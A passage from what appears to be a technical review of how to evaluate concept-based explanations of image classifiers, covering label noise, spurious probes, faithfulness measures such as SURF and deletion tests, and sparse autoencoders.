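If the discriminator does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and the divergence is zero. If it makes no mistakes, the divergence is 2 and the bound adds 1 to the error, so the bound would hold even if every yes-or-no answer were wrong. If the discriminator is wrong 10% of the time, the bound still adds 0.8. The bound guarantees little when the datasets are easy to tell apart, but the divergence may still rank auxiliary datasets by how well their concepts transfer.

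On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues paired each of the four kinds of image with every other, and the divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error. They also compared CUB's bird photographs with the images in Broden and found a correlation above 0.85. But two datasets allow only four pairings, two of which match a dataset with itself, so this second correlation may show little more than that concepts work better on the kind of data they came from.

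The argument also needs λ to be small. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that the images change but the meaning of each concept does not, so that one labelling rule is correct for both datasets. But that rule may not be a linear function of the embedding. Suppose stripes raise one number in the embeddings of abstract patterns but lower it in the embeddings of single objects. "Striped" means the same in both, but no single weight on that number detects stripes in both datasets.

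The discriminator can also raise false alarms because it responds to any difference between the datasets. If all the auxiliary images have brighter backgrounds, it may separate the two datasets perfectly even though the vector for "red" works equally well on both.

The divergence is appealing mainly because its discriminator needs no concept labels. But the published procedure takes its examples without the concept from the task's own data, so someone has to know which of those images lack it. Choosing these images at random would probably work for a rare concept, but not for "wing" in a dataset of birds.

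### When the labels are wrong

Using the task's own images avoids this shift, but then another model usually has to supply the labels. Whether its mistakes matter depends on how they relate to the embedding. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for the usual case, in which the projection is a linear layer with a standard loss:

1. For one image, the gradient of the loss is the difference between score and label, multiplied by the embedding.
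2. Training on the substitute labels c̃ ends when the average of (score − c̃) × embedding is zero.
3. With the true labels c, the gradient at the same point is the average of (score − c) × embedding. Since score − c equals (score − c̃) + (c̃ − c), and the part with score − c̃ averages to zero, only the label error c̃ − c remains.
4. The projection is therefore also optimal for the true labels if E[(c̃ − c) ⊗ f(x)] = 0.

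The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each concept's error by each number in the embedding. Each of these products must average to zero. This holds if the labels are perfect. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, it also holds if the errors are random, because they cancel out.

An example shows what does and does not cancel. Take four equally common objects whose embeddings record redness (1 for red, −1 for blue) and roundness (1 for spheres, −1 for cubes). Suppose a model labels every sphere as red. Only the blue sphere, at (−1, 1), gets a wrong label, so the average of error times embedding is (−0.25, 0.25). The best linear fit to these labels is

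score = 0.75 + 0.25 × redness + 0.25 × roundness

which gives blue spheres and red cubes the same score of 0.75. The score for "red" has become partly a score for "sphere".

Suppose instead that a quarter of the labels flip at random. The average is (−0.25, 0), and the best fit is 0.5 + 0.25 × redness. Red objects score 0.75 and blue ones 0.25, so a cut-off at 0.5 still sorts them correctly.

The random errors cancel for roundness but not for redness, because a flip can only remove the label from a red object or add it to a blue one. The errors are therefore negatively correlated with redness, and the stated condition does not strictly hold. Random flips shrink the scores towards the middle without changing the concept vector's direction, which explains the concept accuracy of 0.98 with 25% label errors better than the stated condition does. Schmalwasser and colleagues found no significant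 correlations between random flips and individual numbers in the embedding, perhaps because each number reflects a concept only weakly.

The errors in the labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated with the embedding, both on Elements and on the first 50 bird attributes in CUB. On Elements, Grounding DINO was the best of the three by this criterion, with an average absolute correlation of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. The order is reversed under the fixed rule, where accuracy was 0.04 for Grounding DINO, 0.54 for CLIP and 0.78 for DINOv3.

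One reason may be that correlation does not depend on the size of the errors, which is why Schmalwasser and colleagues say both quantities matter. The average also weights all correlations equally, although in the example only the correlation with roundness, not redness, is harmful. And the labels were used in different methods, Grounding DINO's in VLG-CBM and the others in LF-CBM, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The average correlation is therefore a poor basis for choosing a labelling model.

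Grounding DINO's result on Elements is also a poor guide to its performance on photographs. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but often failed to detect the other concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute these failures to its training on natural images rather than on geometric shapes on a white background.

Concept accuracy, the cosine with the true direction and the fixed rule all require true concept labels, and so does measuring the label errors or their correlation with the embedding. Anyone with many true labels could train on them directly. Someone with only a small labelled sample can still use these measures to check whether a labelling model is good enough to label the rest of the data.

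### Accurate scores from different directions

Vectors learned from randomly flipped labels have a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the "true" directions, which are vectors trained on the full task dataset with correct labels. This is unexpectedly low, because random label errors should not change the direction of a concept vector. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain in their appendix how they computed the figure, but not why it is so low.

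All four sets of vectors learned from imperfect labels have cosines between 0.02 and 0.05, although their fixed-rule accuracies range from 0.04 to 0.98. The labels are therefore probably not the cause of the low cosines. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM train their projections differently from the method in the first four rows, and different training procedures can produce different vectors that work equally well.

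Very different vectors can separate the same examples perfectly. If a network records redness twice, red objects might be at (3, 3) and blue ones at (−3, −3). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, but their cosine similarity is zero. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that this is common in practice. They fitted a linear classifier, or probe, for each of 148 concepts, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but different optimisation methods produced markedly different vectors.

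A vector that detects a concept well may also differ from the direction in which the concept moves the embedding. Suppose redness adds (1, 0) to an embedding, while lighting adds varying multiples of (10, 1). The vector (1, −10) cancels the lighting and detects red perfectly, but its cosine similarity with (1, 0) is only 0.10. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows this effect in simulated embeddings. Classifier-based vectors deviated from the concept's direction because they suppressed such disturbances, while a method based on the difference between group means recovered the direction.

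Stein and colleagues' mean embeddings, which point from the rest of the data towards a group, are vectors of this second type. A low cosine similarity between such a vector and a classifier-based one does not show that either is misnamed. An accurate score also does not show that its vector is one of the directions the model combines to build its embeddings.

### Scores that are right for the wrong reason

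A concept score fitted to minimise error on the task's data can still rely on something that merely accompanies the concept. If most horses in the photographs stand on grass, a score for "horse" that also responds to grass may have a lower error than one that responds to horses alone.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested for this in a ResNet-50. They trained a probe for each concept, collected images that it wrongly classified as showing the concept, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the concept. The second probe's training data contained no examples of the concept, yet the probe detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe.

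This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the first probe, which did learn from horses, selected the images for the second. If the first probe misclassified cows as horses, the second could learn about four-legged animals rather than grass.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' test with altered backgrounds is more convincing. When they replaced the background of each test image with a random one, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1% (guessing gives 50%). The accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Some of the drop may come from the edited images looking unnatural, but the outline probes were more accurate on the same images.

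By Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition, the ordinary probe is better if the task uses ordinary photographs, and the outline probe is better if backgrounds vary freely. Testing with varied backgrounds seems more appropriate for an explanation, because readers will not take "horse" to mean "horse or pasture".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also measure how much flipping an image or adding noise changes a concept's score, relative to how much it changes the whole embedding. Every method got above 0.9 out of 1 on this measure, but a random vector would also get close to 1, because it would be nearly perpendicular to almost any change in the embedding. Like downstream accuracy, this measure needs a random-concept control.

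Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled if it also separates images by another concept, as when the vector for "striped" gives red objects higher scores. In a study of skin lesions, they found that the choice of examples without the concept could substantially change what a vector meant. A name such as "striped" is therefore an incomplete definition, because the vector's meaning also depends on which images the striped ones were compared with.

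Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models on CUB by checking whether the concepts that contributed most to a prediction were present in the photograph. In many cases they were not, and when they were, the part of the image that raised the score was often the whole bird or the wrong part of it. The presence test is somewhat too strict, because a concept's absence can be a legitimate reason for a prediction. For example, if "red" has a negative coefficient for a species and a negative score in the photograph, it contributes positively to the prediction, and we would expect the bird to have no red.

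Some measures of "alignment" do not test whether concept scores match the concepts' names. *LogicCBMs* (2025) measures concept alignment by the similarity of concept scores among images in the same class. A meaningless concept would get a perfect result if it gave every image in a class the same score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead compares each component of a model with lists of valid and spurious concepts. This can reveal that a component represents something undesirable, but the result depends on which concepts the user lists.

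The gap between classification and concept quality also appears with real images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared several bottleneck models on three datasets with expert concept labels. The models were trained on labels from vision-language models but used the experts' list of concepts, so a badly chosen vocabulary could not explain poor concept quality. In many cases the models predicted the right class from poor concepts, and across the experiments classification performance and concept quality were not strongly correlated.

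## Whether the concepts reproduce the model's own outputs

A concept score can track the concept it is named after perfectly even if the model's output doesn't depend on that concept. Testing whether an explanation accounts for the output requires comparing the two directly, including on inputs the model gets wrong.

### The gap between a model and its surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja's definition of faithfulness becomes a measure if one averages the gap between the model's output and that of a surrogate that receives only the explanation. Let φ(x) be the model's output for an input x, E(x) the explanation, s the surrogate and d a distance between outputs. The explanation's error is then

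∫ d(φ(x), s(E(x))) dx

over all inputs, which in practice means an average over a test set. The explanation consists of the input's concept scores and, for each class, a number for the importance of each concept.

The definition doesn't specify which surrogate to use, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should represent the calculation a reader would do to get from the explanation to the prediction, so it should be simple and use everything the explanation shows. The distance should cover all classes, not just the predicted one.

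They apply this to the last layer of a classifier, where the head is linear apart from the softmax. Before the softmax, the head computes a logit for each class, which is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant.

### Measures that rebuild the embedding

The two older frozen-head tests differ in how they rebuild the embedding. If h is the embedding, P the concept projection, R the explanation method's own reconstruction and f the head, the surrogate from ICE, a method based on matrix factorisation, computes

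ŷ = f(R(P(h)))

Besides agreement on the most likely class, ICE reports the average of |yₜ − ŷₜ|/|yₜ|, where y is the model's own logits and t is the correct class. The calculation does not use the concept importances, so an explanation could swap the importances of "red" and "sphere" without changing its score.

Yeh and colleagues introduced the completeness score in 2020 with their method ConceptSHAP. It replaces R with a trained two-layer network ψ. The score is

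completeness = (accuracy with ŷ − aᵣ) / (accuracy of the model − aᵣ)

where aᵣ is the accuracy of random guessing. With four equally common classes, aᵣ is 25%. If the model is right 85% of the time and the surrogate 70%, completeness is 45/60 = 0.75.

Both accuracies are measured against the correct labels, so the completeness score does not measure how often the surrogate agrees with the model. If the surrogate were right 88% of the time, completeness would be 1.05, even though the surrogate would disagree with the model on at least 3% of inputs.

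The trained network ψ may also learn to rebuild the embedding from meaningless concept scores, since enough random projections preserve the embedding. The head then gives its usual output, and the concepts are rated highly because of ψ. A reader who sees only the concept scores and importances does not see ψ, which has about a million parameters in Kumar and Ahuja's version, and so cannot follow how the concepts lead to the prediction.

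SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024) applies a frozen-head test to CLIP. It writes an image's embedding as a sparse sum of text concepts, then uses the rebuilt embedding for CLIP's original task of choosing between candidate captions. The part of the embedding that the concepts fail to rebuild can affect this choice only if it points towards some captions more than others. This test has the same weakness as completeness if only accuracy is reported. For example, Trager and colleagues' sums of ideal words raised CLIP's accuracy on one dataset by departing from its original caption embeddings. The share of images that keep the same label after rebuilding would be more informative.

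### A surrogate with nothing to train

Kumar and Ahuja propose an alternative called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF, which copies the form of the linear head. Suppose the three-number model has a class "tomato" with weights (2, 1, 0). The red sphere at (3, 4, 0) gets a logit of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. An explanation with scores of 3 for "red" and 4 for "sphere", and importances of 2 and 1, gives the same result. In general, SURF computes the logit of class i as

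ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ P(h; Vᵢ)ₖ

where αᵢₖ is the importance of concept k for the class and P(h; Vᵢ)ₖ is its score. In the check described below, Kumar and Ahuja then add the head's constant for the class. The surrogate has no parameters to train, so it cannot repair bad concepts.

SURF measures two kinds of error. The logit error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all inputs and classes. The probability error is ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, averaged over inputs, where p and p̂ are the probabilities from the model and the surrogate. It is the share of probability that must move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. The logit error can be large even when the probability error is small. For example, adding 3 to every logit produces a logit error of 3 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Similarly, if the model is nearly certain of one class, the surrogate can get the logits of the other classes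 badly wrong with little effect on the probabilities.

To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja applied it to three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 retrained on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. The "exact" explanation has one concept per class, which is the direction of the head's weight vector for that class, and the vector's length is the concept's importance. The second explanation keeps these concepts but draws the importances at random, and the third also draws the concept vectors at random. The error should therefore increase from the first explanation to the third. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each surrogate's top class matched the model's, and the probability error.

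| Measure | Agreement, exact | Agreement, random importances | Agreement, all random | Prob. error, exact | Prob. error, random importances | Prob. error, all random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0 | 9.0 | 97.6 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP, trained on logits | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 100 | 97.5 | 1.3 | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

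The standard ConceptSHAP measure wrongly ranks random concepts above the exact ones, with 97.6% agreement for the random concepts and 9.0% for the exact ones. Both figures count against the measure. The 9.0% is probably a failure of training, because a network of this size could represent the exact solution. When training works, random concepts can score well, as they did here even though their logits were off by 168 on average.

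ICE detects random concepts but not random importances, because its calculation doesn't use the importances. This is a fault only if the importances count as part of the explanation.

Only SURF passes the check. When the importances are random, agreement hardly falls, while the probability error rises from 0 to 0.862, almost the value for a completely random explanation. However, much of this increase is probably due to the scale of the random importances. Kumar and Ahuja drew them from between 0 and 1, and the correct class's logit was off by 83% on average, as would happen if the random values were much smaller than the true ones.

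Probability error is very sensitive to the scale of the logits. Suppose one class has a logit of 10 and the other hundred have logits of 0, so the model gives the first class a probability of 0.995. If an explanation has all the right concepts in the right proportions but halves every logit, that probability falls to 0.60 and the probability error is 0.40. The halving makes no difference to a reader who uses the importances only to compare concepts. Fitting a single scale factor for each explanation method before measuring the error would remove this effect, and would give the surrogate far too little freedom to make random concepts reproduce the model's outputs.

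### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts without labels, with five concepts per class. CRAFT and ICE both use matrix factorisation. CDISCO uses singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by a subspace instead of a single direction. The sparse autoencoder learned 505 concepts for all classes together, with five active at a time. The table gives results for three networks retrained on Caltech-101. The last row repeats the random explanation from the check, which had only one concept per class.

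| Method | Logit error, ResNet-50 | Prob. error, ResNet-50 | Agreement, ResNet-50 | Prob. error, VGG11 | Agreement, VGG11 | Prob. error, InceptionV3 | Agreement, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2 | 0.567 | 62.4 | 0.226 | 72.0 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7 | – | – | – | – |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4 | 0.738 | 83.3 | 0.327 | 89.1 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9 | 0.616 | 93.7 | 0.595 | 50.3 |
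| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6 | 0.844 | 51.0 | 0.652 | 8.4 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3 | 0.884 | 1.1 | 0.754 | 9.7 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2 | 0.936 | 0.4 | 0.847 | 1.5 |
| Random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3 | – | – | – | – |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful to the model. Even in the best result, 0.195, the explanation puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. On ResNet-50, four of the seven methods have a larger logit error than the random-concept explanation, which does little more than predict a logit near zero for every class.

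Methods that do badly on agreement mostly do badly on probability error too. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.89 for ResNet-50, 0.83 for VGG11 and 0.89 for InceptionV3. But the sparse autoencoder has the lowest probability error on all three networks and the highest agreement on none. On ResNet-50, four methods agree with the model on about 99% of images, while their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628. Agreement on the top class, like downstream accuracy, therefore does not capture large differences in how well the concepts reproduce the full output. Kumar and Ahuja did not train new classifiers on the concept scores, so the experiment does not show how downstream accuracy would have ranked the methods.

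Some of the differences may come from the importances. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variance each concept accounts for. They are useful for ranking concepts but are not coefficients in a sum. A concept that counts against a class can still account for much of the variance, and SURF would add it instead of subtracting it. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importance of a concept direction v to f · v, where f is the head's weight vector for the class. This follows MCD's definition of relevance and is the coefficient SURF needs.

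Results on a second task fit this explanation. Kumar and Ahuja tested a network that predicts whether face photographs show attributes such as a certain hair colour. MCD reproduced 96.6% of the network's answers and the sparse autoencoder 81.9%, but CRAFT reproduced only 19.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. This could happen if CRAFT's surrogate nearly always answered "present" and most attributes were absent. CRAFT's concept scores and importances are never negative, so combining them cannot produce the negative logit that "absent" requires. In that case, the result would show that CRAFT's importances do not work as coefficients, not that its concepts are wrong.

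Kumar and Ahuja offer two other reasons for the poor results. Most methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts describe other images badly, and SURF counts errors on all the classes. Most methods also don't require the concepts to add up to the logits. In ICE, MCD and HU-MCD they do add up, but only with a remainder that no reader could interpret.

The ranking of the classes the model did not predict is a less convincing test. On ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the surrogate's logits and the model's was at most 0.37. But the network was trained with label smoothing, which encourages equal probabilities for all the wrong classes, so their order may be mostly noise.

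On a third task, estimating age from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the model's output by 3.67 years on average, while the model's estimates were wrong by 5.14 years. Such an explanation might be good enough to show roughly why the model gives a face a high age, but not to explain an error of two or three years.

Using more concepts did not reliably reduce the errors. As Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, and the other four methods improved little or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

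### A perfect score for an empty explanation

The exact explanation gets a perfect score on SURF but gives a reader little information. In the tomato example, its only concept would be (2, 1, 0)/√5, with an importance of √5. The red sphere scores 10/√5 on this concept, and multiplying by √5 gives the correct logit of 10. But the explanation amounts to "the model chose tomato because the picture scored high for tomato". "Red" and "sphere", with importances of 2 and 1, reproduce the logit equally well and are much more informative.

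SURF therefore cannot distinguish a helpful explanation from an empty one, and preferring fewer concepts would favour the empty one. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF measures only one aspect of an explanation's quality and recommend combining it with a test of interpretability.

Even when concepts reproduce the model's outputs with zero error, this is weak evidence that they are the directions from which the model builds its embeddings. The ResNet-50's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, but its 101 logits depend on at most 101 directions. An explanation could misdescribe the other 95% of the dimensions without affecting the output.

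### Deleting and inserting concepts

Other tests change the concepts and observe what happens to the output. *FACE* uses two of them. It extracts r = 25 concepts for each class by matrix factorisation and ranks them by importance. The deletion test sets the scores of the k most important concepts to zero, rebuilds the embedding and passes it to the frozen head. If Accₖ is the resulting accuracy, the deletion score is

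C-Del = (1/(r + 1)) Σₖ₌₁ʳ (Acc₀ − Accₖ)

The insertion test starts with all scores at zero and restores the concepts in order of importance. Its score is the area under the accuracy curve, scaled to a maximum of 1:

C-Ins = (1/r) ∫₀ʳ Accₖ dk

Higher values are better for both. *FACE* uses only images that the model classifies correctly, so accuracy here is the same as agreement with the model. For the same reason, the tests do not show whether the concepts can explain the model's mistakes.

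The method that *FACE* proposes adds a second term to ordinary matrix factorisation. With embeddings A, weights U, concept vectors V and head h, it minimises

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UVᵀ))

The first term is the error in reconstructing the embeddings. The second, weighted by λ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the reconstruction changes the predicted probabilities. The table compares the method with ICE and CRAFT on ImageNet and COCO images, using a ResNet-34.

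| Method | Rebuilding error, ImageNet | Divergence, ImageNet | C-Ins, ImageNet | C-Del, ImageNet | Rebuilding error, COCO | Divergence, COCO | C-Ins, COCO | C-Del, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |

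In all six combinations of dataset and network in the paper, ICE had the lowest error in rebuilding the embeddings and FACE had the lowest divergence. On ImageNet, however, ICE was the worst method on all three measures that involve the output. This is clear evidence that faithfulness to the embedding can conflict with faithfulness to the output, although FACE had the advantage of being trained on the divergence.

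Accuracy is again the less sensitive measure. For images of English springers, a breed of dog, all three methods preserved the predicted class, but ICE and CRAFT changed the probabilities considerably. Even FACE's divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet is not negligible. Pinsker's inequality, which the paper uses to justify its method, guarantees only that, on average, no more than √(0.220/2) = 0.33 of the probability moves between classes.

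The deletion and insertion tests sometimes rank methods differently. CRAFT does better than ICE on deletion in all six combinations, but ICE does better on insertion in three. Results can also depend on how the optimisation starts. For the class "golf", FACE had a deletion score of 0.92 when it started from a decomposition of the data, but only 0.39 when it started from random values.

An explanation can also score highly on both tests while showing only that an image looks like a typical member of its class. Suppose the first concept for a class is the average embedding of its correctly classified images. The class has the largest logit for each of these images, so with a linear head it also has the largest logit for their average. Inserting this concept alone will therefore usually restore the right answer, and deleting it removes most of what the images have in common.

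### Two objections to deletion, and some replies

Kumar and Ahuja exclude deletion tests from their comparison because they consider them unreliable. Their first objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept properly. Setting a concept's score to zero should remove that concept and nothing else, but often it does not. In the badly labelled pair from the first section, the red sphere at (3, 4, 0) is 3 times (1, 1, 0), called "red", plus 1 times (0, 1, 0), called "sphere". Deleting "red" leaves (0, 1, 0), which reduces the roundness from 4 to 1. If a shape classifier requires a roundness of at least 2 for a sphere, its answer changes, and the test result wrongly suggests that the classifier relies on colour.

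Zero may also be a meaningful value. If the third number records the brightness of the background, setting it to zero makes the background black instead of leaving its brightness unknown. Averaging the output over the values the concept could have taken would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

The second objection is that deletion can create embeddings that no real input would produce, and the model may behave unpredictably on them. Kumar and Ahuja cite research on explanations based on parts of the input, which showed that someone can alter a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that the explanation hides the model's dependence on an undesirable feature.

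This objection has much less force when the head is linear. If a concept v has weight u in the embedding h, and f is the head's weight vector for some class, then after deletion the logit is

f · (h − uv) = f · h − u(f · v)

*FACE* deletes concepts at the last layer of networks with linear heads, so the logit falls by exactly the deleted concept's contribution, even if the new embedding is unrealistic. Unpredictable behaviour remains a serious objection to tests that delete pixels or change earlier layers, because many nonlinear steps follow those changes.

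Deletion can also detect errors that SURF misses. Suppose that all the test images show either red spheres at (3, 3, 0) or blue cubes at (−3, −3, 0), and that the head's output depends only on roundness. An explanation that names "red" as the only important concept can still reproduce every logit exactly, so it gets a perfect SURF score. Deleting redness from the red sphere's embedding gives (0, 3, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the explanation is wrong. This embedding is unlike any in the test set, but separating two concepts that always occur together requires an embedding in which they don't.

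Deletion tests and SURF have led to different conclusions about whether HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD. HU-MCD's creators claimed that it was, based on a deletion test. Using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja found that HU-MCD was more faithful only for small numbers of concepts, while MCD was more faithful for larger numbers. SURF works only at the last layer, because it assumes that the output is a linear function of the concepts, so a deletion test may still be the best option for earlier layers.

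### Testing a bottleneck instead of the original model

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness resemble single steps of the insertion and deletion tests. Sufficiency measures how well the output is preserved when only the most important concepts are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when they are removed. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, cite both as evidence that concepts shared by several image models are faithful. One of those models, DINOv2, learned from images without labels and has no classification head of its own, so researchers must decide what counts as its output before they can measure faithfulness to it. Zhu and Luo's shared concepts explain only 54% of the variance of the embeddings, yet classification from the rebuilt embeddings reached 86% accuracy.

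*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two tests to a bottleneck built on CLIP. The bottleneck scores the image and each class name on every concept, sets negative scores to zero, and multiplies the two scores for each concept. In the version with sparse explanations, the logit for a class is the sum of the five largest products, up to scaling. Classes can be added by name, without a new classifier.

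This design guarantees a good result on one version of the sufficiency test. If we keep only the five image concepts that contributed most to the predicted class, that class's sum stays the same, while the sums for other classes stay the same or fall. The prediction therefore cannot change, whatever the concepts mean.

Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of raising the scores of concepts present in an image. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. As a control, they shuffled which labels were assigned to which concepts, so the intervention raised the wrong scores. Accuracy was then 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB. They conclude that the improvement depends on the meaning of the concepts.

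The bottleneck's output clearly depends on which concept scores one raises. It is less certain that the output depends on what the concepts mean, because Shi and colleagues label the training images as VLG-CBM does, looking only for concepts listed for the correct class. If they labelled the test images the same way, each label would also be a clue to the class, and raising the labelled scores could help even if the concepts had meaningless names. The shuffled control removes both the meaning and the clue, so it cannot separate their effects.

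These tests also concern the bottleneck's decisions, not CLIP's. Without training images from the bird dataset, CLIP identified 62.3% of the birds correctly and the bottleneck identified 36.3%. The two must therefore give different answers for at least 26% of the photographs, however well the concepts explain the bottleneck's answers.

People's preferences between explanations do not show whether the concepts reproduce the model's own outputs. Shi and colleagues showed participants images with the correct label and asked them to compare explanations from the bottleneck and from SpLiCE. For the version trained on ImageNet, participants found the bottleneck's concepts more relevant to the image in 64.52% of cases. They could judge how well the concepts described an image without knowing what either model had predicted.

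### Contributions that add up exactly

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) needs no surrogate because it makes the concepts part of the model. It inserts a sparse autoencoder after one layer of a network trained on ImageNet and replaces the embedding with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the later layers receive only what the concepts supply.

The method needs a special kind of network made of B-cos units. A unit with weights w of length one turns its input x into

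(w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where B is a fixed number greater than 1. For any given input, one can treat the cosine factor as a constant, which makes the output a weighted sum of the inputs. Applying this through all the later layers gives each logit as an exact sum of concept contributions. In one picture, for example, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

The sum is exact, but a concept's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it. For example, a unit with B = 2, weights (0, 1) and input (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8, so its output is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The first input contributes 0 and the second contributes 3.2. Yet setting the first input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 4, an increase of a quarter. The contributions treat the cosine as constant, but it depends on both inputs.

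The claim that the contributions identify the most important concepts therefore needs a separate test. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted the same concepts in three orders, based on contributions, gradients and Sobol indices, so any fault in the deletion procedure affected all three. Accuracy and the top logit fell fastest with the order based on contributions, especially in earlier layers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Sobol indices, because the group used far fewer samples per concept than CRAFT does. With thousands of concepts, even this rough estimate took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

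In the earlier layers, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image. The group suspects that they represent the average embedding, which the autoencoder has to rebuild from concepts because it has no constant term. A concept that is always present cannot explain why the model assigns different classes to different images, yet deleting it causes a steep fall in accuracy, which counts as a good result in a deletion test. When the group protected these concepts from deletion, the collapse disappeared, but ordering concepts by their contributions still worked best.

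Exact contributions can also explain mistakes. When the model classified a picture of basketball as volleyball, balls, jerseys and limbs were among the concepts that contributed to the logits for both classes. A test that used only correctly classified images would not have covered this case.

The sums are exact only for the network with the autoencoder in place. On ImageNet, its accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the same network without it. The later layers stay frozen, so this is a frozen-head test. The result is fairly good, although accuracy again does not show how often the two networks agree. The method provides no exact sum for an ordinary ResNet-50, which is not built from B-cos units.

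## Whether sparse autoencoders that score well recover a model's features

A decomposition can reproduce a model's outputs without using the directions from which the model builds its embeddings. Sparse autoencoders are a popular attempt to find those directions without labels. They are used mostly on language models, which have a separate embedding for each token (a word or part of a word). The method is based on the hypothesis, called superposition, that a network can represent more features than its embeddings have dimensions, because each feature has its own direction and only a few are active for any one input.

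### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. For an embedding h, the encoder computes a list of activations,

z = f(Eh + b)

where the function f makes most activations zero and none negative. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding as

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a concept vector, or dictionary entry, and its activation is its weight in the sum. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average of

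‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large activations, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. The dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the embedding has numbers. For example, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries for the 2,304-number embeddings of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

This original design is called the ReLU autoencoder, after its function f. Later designs control sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each embedding, which suits data where every input contains about the same number of features. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of activations kept per embedding, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each dictionary entry, and Matryoshka autoencoders train a series of nested dictionaries. All these designs, including the original, assume that a feature is a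 single direction that is either absent or present to some positive degree.

A sparsity penalty can favour storing combinations of concepts over storing each concept separately. In the three-number model, a dictionary with "red" at (1, 0, 0) and "sphere" at (0, 1, 0) reconstructs the red sphere at (3, 4, 0) with activations of 3 and 4, which add 7λ to the loss. A dictionary with an entry for "red sphere" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) needs only one activation of 5, which adds 5λ. Three colours and three shapes need six entries if stored separately and nine if stored as combinations. An autoencoder with room for all nine can therefore lower its loss by storing combinations, even if the model itself represents each object as the sum of a colour and a shape.

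### Four ways to score a dictionary

Researchers commonly judge the result by four measures:

- *Explained variance* is 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average embedding. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.
- *Sparse probing* trains a new classifier for a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, on just a few entries. These are the entries whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept.
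- *Automated interpretability* uses one language model to describe an entry from passages that activate it. A second model then predicts from the description which other passages activate the entry, and the score is its accuracy.
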